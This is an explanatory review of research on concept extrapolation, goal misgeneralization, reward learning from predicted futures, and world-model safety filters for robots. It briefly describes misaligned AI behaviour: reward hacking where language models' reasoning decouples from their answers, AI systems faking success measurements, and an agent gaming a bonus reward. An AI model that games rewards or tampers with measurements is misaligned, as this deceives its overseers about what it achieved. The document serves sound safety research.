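*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a set of images that Aligned AI made to test that stage. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every face that isn't smiling has SAD. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word, and a validation set has equal numbers of each.

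An ordinary network trained on the labelled images might learn to read the words, because they are more prominent than the expressions. That would be a mistake if its designers wanted to detect emotions but not if they wanted to read text, and the labels fit both purposes. An entrant in the benchmark therefore has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then choose between them by labelling one conflicting image, such as a smiling face marked SAD, and the system uses the chosen classifier on every later image.

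The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. A lower mix rate makes the task harder because the algorithm has fewer images that distinguish the two concepts. A score of 75% is easy to reach in a balanced test, because two classifiers that both rely only on the words will get all the words and half the expressions right. Aligned AI's own method, unpublished at the time, scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. Over mix rates from 0 to 30%, it averaged 0.903, where 1 is perfect.

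One commenter thought the task was closer to clustering than to distribution shift. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and use the labelled images to recognise the smiling HAPPY group and the unsmiling SAD group. It could then assign the two labels to the two leftover groups in both possible ways, producing the two classifiers. This works if the expression and the word are the most obvious differences among the images. Otherwise, the algorithm will find other groups, and two classifiers may not be enough.

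Someone else asked what would stop contestants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the text. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses the contestants' own knowledge of what the features are. That rule is sensible for a contest, but a commenter pointed out that anyone buying a safety system would want it to contain such knowledge.

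The benchmark's designers place the task between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. A full Bayesian learner would have "reads faces" and "reads words" among its hypotheses before it saw an image in which the face and the word conflict. Ordinary training produces one classifier and doesn't use unlabelled images. In this task, the algorithm must generate the rival hypotheses when new images make the difference between them relevant.

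### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) published a method for doing this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would label these photographs perfectly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between them.

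Their network has a shared body and several heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head *i*, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. L_xent is the usual penalty for getting labelled examples wrong, so every head has to fit the labels. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on unlabelled images, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Written out, it is D_KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ)p(ŷⱼ)), the divergence between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur if the heads were independent. L_reg keeps each head's overall proportion of "cow" and "camel" answers close to an expected proportion. Without it, a head could satisfy the other terms by calling every unlabelled animal a cow.

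The mutual information penalty discourages two heads from using the same feature, even if they give opposite answers on every unlabelled image. Rewarding disagreement would be simpler, but it would encourage such opposite answers. If each head answers "cow" half the time, two heads have one bit of mutual information whether they always agree or always disagree. The penalty is zero only when their answers are independent.

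To choose a head, the system requests labels for the images where the heads differ most and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, but in one experiment a single label was enough. A person can also choose a head by looking at which part of an image each one depends on, which requires no new labels.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, altered so that bird and background always matched in the labelled images. The chosen head was right 82.4% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. By the same measure, an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%, and using the extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks had probably learned to rely on the background. Retraining with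 different random seeds exposed hidden differences between models in the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, but it can evidently leave a strong shortcut in place.

The independence penalty has a drawback when conflicts are rare. Suppose two concepts each apply to half of the unlabelled images and conflict on 10% of them. The correct pair of classifiers then has a mutual information of about 0.53 bits, so the penalty pushes the heads away from the correct answer and toward conflicting on half of the images.

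*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The user supplies a minimum mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, a two-headed version would by default pick the 50 images on which head 1 is most likely to answer "no" and head 2 "yes", and the 50 on which the reverse is most likely. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those 100 images and does not push them to disagree on the other 900. It repeats the selection as training proceeds. If each kind of conflict is at least as common as the user assumed, the correct pair of concepts has the lowest possible loss.

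Results on six datasets depended heavily on that assumption. ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it beat them at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out images jumps, but they admit they chose the threshold for a "jump" knowing the true rates. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. On photographs of cows and camels, for example, one head might learn to rely on the time of day in the unlabelled pictures, and the loss would not prevent this if that head still fitted the labels.

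### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often missed the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

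Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the problem in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. A baseline agent chose randomly among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

The ACE agent began with the same kind of training. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved images from the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. From these images and its earlier experience it produced two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. In the other version, a person compared a picture of a high-scoring situation from each candidate and picked the correct one, which gave the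 agent one bit of information. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps using the chosen reward function.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's small lead over the baseline may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one recorded level, it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. This is good evidence that ACE changed the goal. But the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues did not test an agent trained on the true reward with moved coins, so it is hard to tell how many misses come from a poor reward function and how many from poor play. Unlike the standard agent, the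 ACE agent also practised on the new kind of level, although 100,000 steps is few compared with 200 million.

One bit was enough because there were only two candidates and one of them was right. Choosing among 1,000 candidates would take about ten bits, and choosing cannot find the correct reward function if it is not among the candidates.

Designers also have a simpler solution when they can change the training levels. In the original experiments, the failure became less likely as more training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops a training method that does not require designers to know in advance which levels separate the goals. Minimax regret means keeping the agent's worst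 shortfall from the best achievable reward as small as possible, so the training concentrates on levels where the agent falls far short. This method assumes that such levels are available before deployment and that the reward is reliable in them, and concept extrapolation is most useful when neither assumption holds.

A similar failure appears in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes multiple-choice training in which the reward is correct, but an option's position also predicts it. After training, the models' written reasoning no longer matches the option they select, and this change carries over to data outside the training set. Checking the labels for errors would not have revealed the problem, because every training example is factually and logically sound.

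Outsiders could not check the CoinRun result, because Armstrong and colleagues call ACE "proprietary" and give no loss function. An earlier demonstration, *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, applied the company's methods to the tank parable. One hypothesis used brightness, and a classifier built on another hypothesis sorted the unlabelled tanks correctly. A commenter asked for technical details, adding, "Otherwise I don't know what to take from this post." The 2025 paper gives the loss, the selection procedure and the training settings, and notes that a patent is pending. It covers binary classifiers of images and text, so the details of the game-playing version remain unpublished.

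### Acting before anyone has chosen

A system may have to act before a person can tell it which concept is right. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI trained on videos of happy people. The labels fit both R1, the number of happy people, and R2, the number of videos of happy people. Armstrong suggests the system could maximise a conservative mix of the two, such as log(R1) + log(R2).

Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and one unit can support one happy person or produce 1,000 videos. If it spends *x* units on people, R1 = *x* and R2 = 1,000(100 − *x*). The mix is then

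log(*x*) + log(100 − *x*) + log(1,000)

The low price of videos only adds a constant to the sum, so it doesn't affect the best choice of *x*. The sum is greatest when 1/*x* = 1/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 50, so the system makes 50 people happy and produces 50,000 videos. If the system instead maximises R1 + R2, which equals 100,000 − 999*x*, the best choice is *x* = 0, so it puts everything into videos and nobody is happy.

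The logarithm thus protects the right concept from a rival that is easier to satisfy, but it wastes half the resources. The size of the protected share also depends on how many rivals are on the list. If nine slightly different hypotheses about videos are listed with the one about people, and the same videos satisfy all nine, the mix becomes log(*x*) + 9 log(100 − *x*) plus a constant, and people get only 10 units. Someone has to decide whether to count near-duplicates separately, which amounts to choosing a prior. A hypothesis that no plan can satisfy is a worse problem. Its reward is always zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every plan scores equally badly.

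The CoinRun experiment does not test this proposal, because the prudent agent maximised a plain average. Each of its two rewards was designed to be given once per level, so neither could outweigh the other the way easily produced videos outweigh people. The average and the logarithmic mix also give different results when the agent can reach either the coin or the wall but not both. The average gives half credit for reaching one, while the logarithmic mix scores that no higher than reaching neither.

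### What the methods need from the new world

All these methods need unlabelled examples from the setting where the concepts give different labels. Lee and colleagues take them from the test distribution, and the CoinRun agent collected them by wandering through levels with moved coins. Wandering is harmless in a game, but a system that controls a power station can't safely explore accidents to find out where its concepts conflict. The HappyFaces team hopes for a method that works from a single image, or even from a predicted one, but nobody has shown such a method yet. The heads also can't be trained to make different predictions based on a feature that never varied in either the labelled or the unlabelled examples.

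Theory supports the worry. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows that two models that agree about every combination of attributes seen so far are guaranteed to agree about unseen combinations only if structural assumptions link the unseen attributes to the observed ones. Examples that vary in only some directions fix only the part of a concept that lies in those directions.

Another objection is that real correlations are seldom perfect. In the original Waterbirds data, as a commenter on HappyFaces noted, some waterbirds do appear on land. These few labelled exceptions fit only the right concept, but an ordinary network can ignore them and still do well on average. Daniels and colleagues tested several methods on the original data, measuring accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary network scored 51.1%, ACE with a 10% minimum mix rate 53.9%, the method of Lee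 and colleagues 67.7%, and ACE with a 50% minimum 70.9%. So the approach can still help when there are exceptions, but a poor guess at the mix rate removes nearly all of the gain. Lee and colleagues had reported between 81% and 86% for their own method, so tuning matters at least as much as the choice of method.

The familiar benchmarks may also be too easy. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) counts Waterbirds among the tractable cases because its misleading signal is simple and changes sharply between settings. Subtle signals spread over many features are harder. In the same paper's test on coloured digits, more data solved much of the problem without any special method. An ordinary classifier trailed a reference model that used grey images by 13 percentage points when both had 500 training examples, and by 3 points when both had 2,000.

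*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped Waterbirds from its final evaluation because the three large vision models it used did not seem to learn the background shortcut. Broad pretraining may have given those models a better inductive bias for birds. That is encouraging for concepts common in their training data, but it doesn't show how the models would handle a concept that people have rarely photographed.

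### Pairs that differ in one respect

If designers know which feature should matter, they can break a correlation by making examples that differ in that feature alone. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for classifiers of unsafe images in *SafetyPairs*. They started with images that violate a written safety policy, each with an explanation of what makes it unsafe. A language model turned the explanation into an editing instruction, such as removing a weapon, and an image editor carried it out. Another automatic step used yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had changed what it should and preserved what it should.

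The check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers then rejected 23% of the rest by hand, leaving 1,510 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe image. Eight vision-language models from 2023 to 2025 judged the images after being given the policy. The best was right 73% of the time, and each model scored between 0.2 and 5 points lower than it did on the ordinary image collection that supplied the unsafe images. By far the most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe, which is a false acceptance. GPT-4o, for example, caught only 39% of the unsafe images.

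Helbling and colleagues also trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images of each kind, and adding the edited safe versions improved performance on new images. In a pair, the background, lighting and people stay almost the same while the label changes, so a classifier that relies on any of these will get one of the two images wrong. However, every safe image in a pair is edited and every unsafe image is an original, so a classifier might learn to detect traces of editing. The improvement on unedited test images suggests that the classifiers did not rely mainly on these traces, at least with these small training sets.

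*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses edited images to correct classifiers trained on data in which an irrelevant feature matches the label in 98% to 100% of cases. In one dataset of tissue images, the hospital that supplied an image always predicts whether it shows a tumour.

Someone has to choose between the concepts before making paired images. Helbling and colleagues could remove the weapon because somebody had already written down that the weapon made the image unsafe. Armstrong and Gorman are more interested in cases where nobody has thought of the distinction until the system encounters it.

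### Conflicts that no picture can show

In HappyFaces and CoinRun, a person can tell which concept was intended by looking at a picture. One reader of Armstrong's work asks what a far more capable system should do when two complicated abstract concepts in its world model give different answers. It can't simply show examples, because the concepts may not correspond to anything a person can see. Perhaps the system could work out for itself how to ask, but it would do so only if it already wanted to know what the person meant. The reader points out that asking would then no longer protect against a system with the wrong motives. Another reader is less worried, arguing that any good scientific reasoner would notice the rival hypotheses and test them by trying each one or asking a person.

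Nobody has to choose between the two concepts when it is already known how their labels will differ. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering, where an AI system may fake the measurements meant to show whether its work succeeded. One task concerns a diamond in a vault. The labelled cases come from a trusted source, in which a good measurement always means a good outcome. In the unlabelled cases, about 10% of the good measurements are fake. Tampering happens only when the real outcome is bad, so wherever the two concepts give different labels, the one that tracks the real outcome gives "no". On the diamond task, ACE scored within one percentage point of the best existing method at distinguishing real successes from fake ones, without using the separate measurements that method relies on.

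That shortcut is not available for liberty, Armstrong's example of a concept that may have no unambiguous extrapolation. A system could find two extensions of liberty that agree on every historical case and describe both clearly, and the people it asked might still disagree about which they meant.

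## Asking people to label imagined futures before an agent acts

An agent that explores to find out where its concepts conflict may cause the accidents it is supposed to learn about. A world model, which predicts what will follow from an action, can instead generate the dangerous situations as predictions for people to label.

The idea grew out of reward modelling, a research programme that Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model learns from a person's feedback, and an agent learns to get high scores from that model. The programme assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier for people than producing the right behaviour. In the basic version, though, the agent produces the outcomes by acting, so a person can label a crash only after it has happened.

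### How ReQueST works

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, moved the labelling ahead of the acting. Their method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts by training a world model on recordings of an agent that moves about at random. The world model also gives a likelihood for any trajectory τ:

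p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step *t* and aₜ is the action taken there.

Next, a search produces trajectories that would be useful to label, and a person labels each step in them as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of four neural networks, which differ only in their random seeds, learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed value, and the reward for a step is the sum of these values, each weighted by the average probability that the four networks give that label. In one task the values were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so a step had a positive expected reward only if its predicted probability of being good was more than ten times that of being unsafe.

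The cycle of searching, labelling and retraining repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The agent then plans by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the actions with the highest total reward.

Each search looks for the trajectory that maximises *J*(τ) + λ log p(τ). *J* estimates how useful a label would be, and the second term favours plausible trajectories. The search may return a trajectory that people cannot interpret if λ is too low, and it stays close to what the agent has already done if λ is too high.

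### Choosing what people see

Ideally, *J* would measure how much a label would improve the agent, but that is too hard to compute, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and run a separate search for each.

Maximising the predicted reward finds the futures that the agent would aim for if it were deployed immediately, including any that the reward model wrongly scores as acceptable. A person can then correct these errors before the agent acts on them. Minimising the predicted reward finds futures that the reward model scores as unsafe. Unsafe futures are rare in ordinary recordings, so without this search the reward model might have few examples of them to learn from. The person can also correct the label of any that are actually harmless.

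The third search looks for disagreement within the ensemble, measured by how far each network's probabilities diverge from the average. If two networks give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is about 0.53 bits. If all four give it 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, and the step may be ambiguous. However, the disagreement is also zero if all four give a deadly step a 1% chance of being unsafe.

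Searching for novelty covers part of that gap. It looks for trajectories whose latent descriptions are far from those already labelled, whatever the networks predict. This is most useful early on, when the networks have too little data for their disagreement to be informative. But distance in the latent space can be a poor guide too. In a test with handwritten digits, many of the "novel" images looked like digits that already had labels.

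### Results with simulated users

In the 2019 experiments, programs supplied the labels in place of human users. In the navigation task, an agent on a flat map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it always started in the lower left corner and rarely went near the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right, with the trap in its way. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines were trained on labels only for what an agent did in training. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

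The high-reward search was useful early in this task. The first demonstrations contained neutral states at the lower left and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these and predicted high reward even further in that direction, so the first high-reward queries were in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, the queries clustered inside the goal.

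These results give little evidence about whether a world model will cover a new setting, because the experiments largely guaranteed that it would. In the navigation task, a query could place the agent anywhere on the map, and Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that queries limited to reachable states should fail. In the digits test, the classifier's training setting had only the digits 5 to 9 and its test setting had only 0 to 4, but the image generator had already been trained on all ten.

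The third task, a car-racing video game, had no such shift between training and test. ReQueST still did better than the baselines, which seldom left the road, so they learned little about unsafe driving. It also did clearly better than labelling random trajectories from the world model, whereas in the other two tasks its advantage over random sampling was mainly speed. When the navigation and digits tests used the same conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour, and sometimes worse.

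No single search was best in every task. Leaving out the disagreement search hurt performance in the digits and navigation tasks, while the low-reward search mattered most in car racing. The novelty search helped with digits at first but later wasted queries.

### A 3D world and human labellers

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people. An agent with a first-person view had to eat three apples, one of which was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

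Twenty contractors, told to stay safe, explored for a total of 160 hours, and their recordings trained the world model. In another 10 hours of labelling, contractors watched 700 short predicted clips and drew a curve for each showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 from searches for high and low predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues did not use the disagreement and novelty searches.

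An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent made very few safety errors but ate only two apples on average. An agent trained with the original three labels instead of curves barely managed one, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple.

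Removing every recording that contained a fall made no significant difference to the agent's safety. This is encouraging. The reward model could learn to keep the agent away from the edge without an example of a fall, because the contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came close. This works only if people can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where only a small change separates a safe state from a broken cup.

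In another version, an ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without any apples. ReQueST's agent, which learned from the contractors' curves instead, was the only one that could do the task, although it sometimes bumped into the blocks in the smaller arenas.

### What a predicted clip can hide

People can label only what the world model can depict. In the 3D experiment, apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to score a clip zero, the neutral value, when it was too blurry to follow. This does little harm if the blur hides an apple, but a badly depicted accident would get the same neutral score. A separate "can't tell" label would at least let the classifier abstain.

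A sharp picture of an imagined future can still be wrong. If one recorded frame in 10,000 shows a spill, a world model that never predicts spills is right about whether there is a spill in 99.99% of frames. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe to plan with. Errors can enter at any stage, from observation to evaluation, and persist when the system updates itself.

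Even an accurate clip may not show the harm. Reddy and colleagues mention drug treatment and public transport as areas where people may be unable to judge a long course of events by watching it. Rahtz and colleagues worry about future systems that tamper with their own rewards in ways people cannot recognise. Both groups suggest giving labellers AI assistance, but neither tested it.

The ensemble does not solve these problems, because all four networks learn from the same clips and labels. Networks that differ only in their random seeds can make the same mistake. For example, two such networks both seemed to rely on the background in bird photographs. Training rival rules to disagree makes shared mistakes less likely, but it cannot reveal a harm that no clip shows.

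Parts of the system that people never label can fail too. Because the contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, the agent would have earned the most reward by standing beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a handwritten bonus for eating, triggered when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then soon dropped to 0.1 or below. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and turning back. The searches for clips had ignored the bonus, so nothing steered them toward this behavior.

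It was also hard to tell before deployment whether a reward model was good enough. Its error on held-out labels predicted the agent's performance poorly, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world task, where the method is meant to avoid such trials.

### Later work

Other researchers soon compared their methods against ReQueST, for instance in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022). A closer successor is *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), which also learns a reward model from feedback on a world model's predictions, but asks people for reasons as well as preferences. By giving reasons, people can specify which feature mattered, which a label alone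 leaves unclear.

The 2026 paper objects that ReQueST has to keep generating clips, collecting labels and retraining. Avoiding that cycle saves labour, but the cycle also exposed the false acceptance in the corner of the navigation map. The paper also objects that earlier methods do not aim for safety during deployment. This seems too strong for the 3D experiment, which measured the agent's falls both in training and after deployment.

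### When 200 labels are nearly enough

Choosing clips carefully may be unnecessary if the boundary is simple. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) used existing recordings of simulated robots on 15 tasks, such as running under a speed limit or steering around hazards. Each run accumulates a cost and is unsafe if the total exceeds a budget. In one experiment, Haroon and Fleming drew 200 runs at random for each task, labelled each run as a whole safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier then selected runs from the full collection for a new agent to imitate. That agent stayed within budget on 11 of the 15 tasks, compared with 12 when imitating only the runs that were truly safe, which requires a label for every run.

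Their main method also succeeded on 12 tasks. It learns to score runs from 1,000 comparisons of short clips and saves the 200 labels for checking the selection. If the check passes, the method certifies that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. Otherwise it issues no certificate. It certified only four tasks. The method has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate, but a certificate that has been issued can be more likely than that to be false. On one task, the method issued certificates in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and all of them were false.

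Each run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so 200 labels give a rough label to about 200,000 states, but the number of states was not the main reason so few labels sufficed. When Haroon and Fleming cut it a hundredfold, the agents still stayed within budget on 10 tasks, and the unsafe share of the selected runs rose only from 29% to 35%. Replacing the bits with exact costs also made little difference. They conclude that safety in these tasks depends on a few features of the state that clearly separate safe runs from unsafe ones. In four of the five speed-limited tasks, the input that most affected the main method's score was the one that defined the cost.

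This resembles the earlier example of ten yes/no features, where 200 labels are plenty if a single feature determines every label. Labels are likely to follow such a simple pattern when the sensors record whatever makes an outcome harmful and a simple rule links those readings to the harm. This is easier to achieve in the benchmark because its labels come from a cost function that someone had already written. Human judgments often depend on more than the sensors record. For example, whether it is safe to serve peanuts depends on who is eating them, which a robot's joint positions do not show.

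A classifier that ranks runs well may not produce a safe agent. On a swimming task, the main method's scores ordered 99.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, and scores from different training seeds agreed more closely than on any of the eight other tasks examined. Only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the agent that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

The labelled runs also have to include the hazard. The trap in ReQueST's navigation task depends on only two coordinates, but the baselines missed it because their agents rarely went there. If 1% of runs contain a hazard, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them. If only 0.1% do, that chance rises to 82%, and searching for futures worth labelling becomes much more valuable than sampling at random.

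## Robots that accept or refuse actions by their predicted outcome

With ReQueST, people judge predicted futures before the agent's deployment. A robot can also use a world model while it is working, to predict the result of each proposed action just before acting. If a classifier rejects the predicted result, the robot does something else. Robotics researchers call this a latent safety filter, because the classifier works on the latent that the world model predicts and doesn't need a picture of the future. The proposed actions can come from a trained controller, a planner or a person steering the robot.

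### From camera image to backup action

Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy describe such a filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. In their main experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. It would be very hard to write a rule for this, because the cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag and the movement of a soft bag is difficult to calculate. The filter repeats these steps 15 times a second:

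1. Two cameras, one of them on the robot's wrist, each take a picture.
2. An image network turns the pictures into a latent, which is a long list of numbers.
3. A controller or a person proposes an action, and the world model predicts the latent that would follow it.
4. A learned function gives the predicted latent a safety score.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out a backup action, chosen to keep it as far from failure as possible.

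The score starts from the 1,300 recordings that the researchers labelled by hand, including 150 demonstrations in which sweets were spilled. A small network then learned a function ℓ that is positive for the latents of safe frames and negative for those of failed ones.

By the time ℓ turns negative, the sweets are on the table. If the arm yanks up the closed end of the bag, a spill may be unavoidable before a single sweet has come out. A method from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends the score from "has failed" to "can no longer avoid failing". It gives each latent *z* the value

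V(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), maxₐ V(*z*′)}

where *z*′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action *a*. V(*z*) is the lowest safety score the robot would meet from *z* onwards if it always chose the best action.

Suppose ℓ is 1 while the bag holds all its sweets, whether it is upright or tipping, and −1 after a spill. If every action the robot can take with a tipping bag leads to a spill, the tipping bag's value is min{1, −1} = −1. The upright bag keeps a value of 1, because the robot can hold it still. The filter therefore allows the robot to hold the bag still and refuses a jerk that would tip it, even though nobody labelled a tipping bag as a failure.

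The latents contain too many numbers for an exact solution, so reinforcement learning approximates V and the backup actions by trial and error inside the world model, where spills do no harm. In one simulation, the robot could touch two blocks but was not supposed to knock them over. In one bad run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but ℓ detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

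To test the filter on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor controller on demonstrations of lifting a sealed bag by the wrong end. When the bag was open, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4, it lost a single Skittle. A good controller lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. However, 15 runs per condition is a small sample, and the method has no formal guarantee because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contain errors.

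The training recordings showed only a red bag on a wooden table. The filter still prevented spills when the bag was green or purple, and when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised these as similar bags but that the world model had not learned how a stiff bag moves.

### Setting the threshold

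Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold on V slightly above zero to allow for numerical errors and delays. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from a sample of actions known to lead to failure.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, aim to accept no more than 2% of hazards. Unlike with V, a high score means danger, and their filter refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold. They set the threshold at the 11th smallest score among 598 hazards held out from training.

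This works because, if a new hazard comes from the same source as the 598, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 599 when added to theirs. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is below the threshold, which would put it among the lowest 11. The probability of that is at most 11/599, or 1.8%. With the 12th smallest score as the threshold, the limit would be 12/599, just over 2%. In general, for *n* calibration hazards and a target of δ, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is δ(*n* + 1) rounded down.

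The argument requires the 599 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Hazards from the same run may resemble each other, so Mootz and colleagues took only one from each run. Exchangeability fails if the robot moves somewhere with different hazards. The filter can also break it, because a robot that keeps switching to backup actions gets into situations it would not otherwise have reached.

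The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. One that scored actions at random would meet the 2% target by refusing about 98% of all actions, safe or not. The guarantee is also an average over all hazards, so the filter can accept some kinds of hazard much more often than 2% of the time. And because the target applies to each hazardous action rather than to a whole run, the risk grows with the number of hazardous actions proposed. If a planner proposes ten in a run and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that the filter accepts at least one is about 18%.

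### Confident predictions of the wrong future

An inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, which is a central concern of Yu's review. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car that must stay out of a circle and a rectangle. The world model's training data contained no recording of the car entering the rectangle. For an action that would drive the car into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map, so a filter that relies on this prediction will accept the action.

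A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch the mistake, but only if it checks the situation and the action together. That combination is unfamiliar, even though the car's predicted position after the jump is ordinary. In a related test with no failures in the training data, Seo and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe cases and the accuracy on unsafe ones. A filter that checked only whether latents were familiar scored 77%, and one that checked latents and actions together scored 92%.

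The paper's own method scored 94%. It trains several small networks to predict the next latent and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure, just as it does a spill. Reachability analysis then keeps the robot out of situations where it would be forced into unfamiliar ones. If even the backup action causes strong disagreement, the robot halts so a person can step in. In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with a filter like the one for the Skittles, and 20% when the filter also checked for disagreement. The share of runs it didn't finish rose from 1% to 8%.

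Seo and colleagues also use conformal calibration, but they calibrate on familiar cases because they have no collection of unfamiliar ones. The calibration therefore limits how often the detector raises a false alarm about a familiar case, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar cases get through. When they raised the threshold by 0.3 in the car test, the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

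A classifier can make errors on inputs that look familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes several cases in which a traffic-sign reader for European cars might fail. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the reader was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The reader may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its designers set up the training. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is least likely to help with this last kind of error, because the input may closely resemble the training images.

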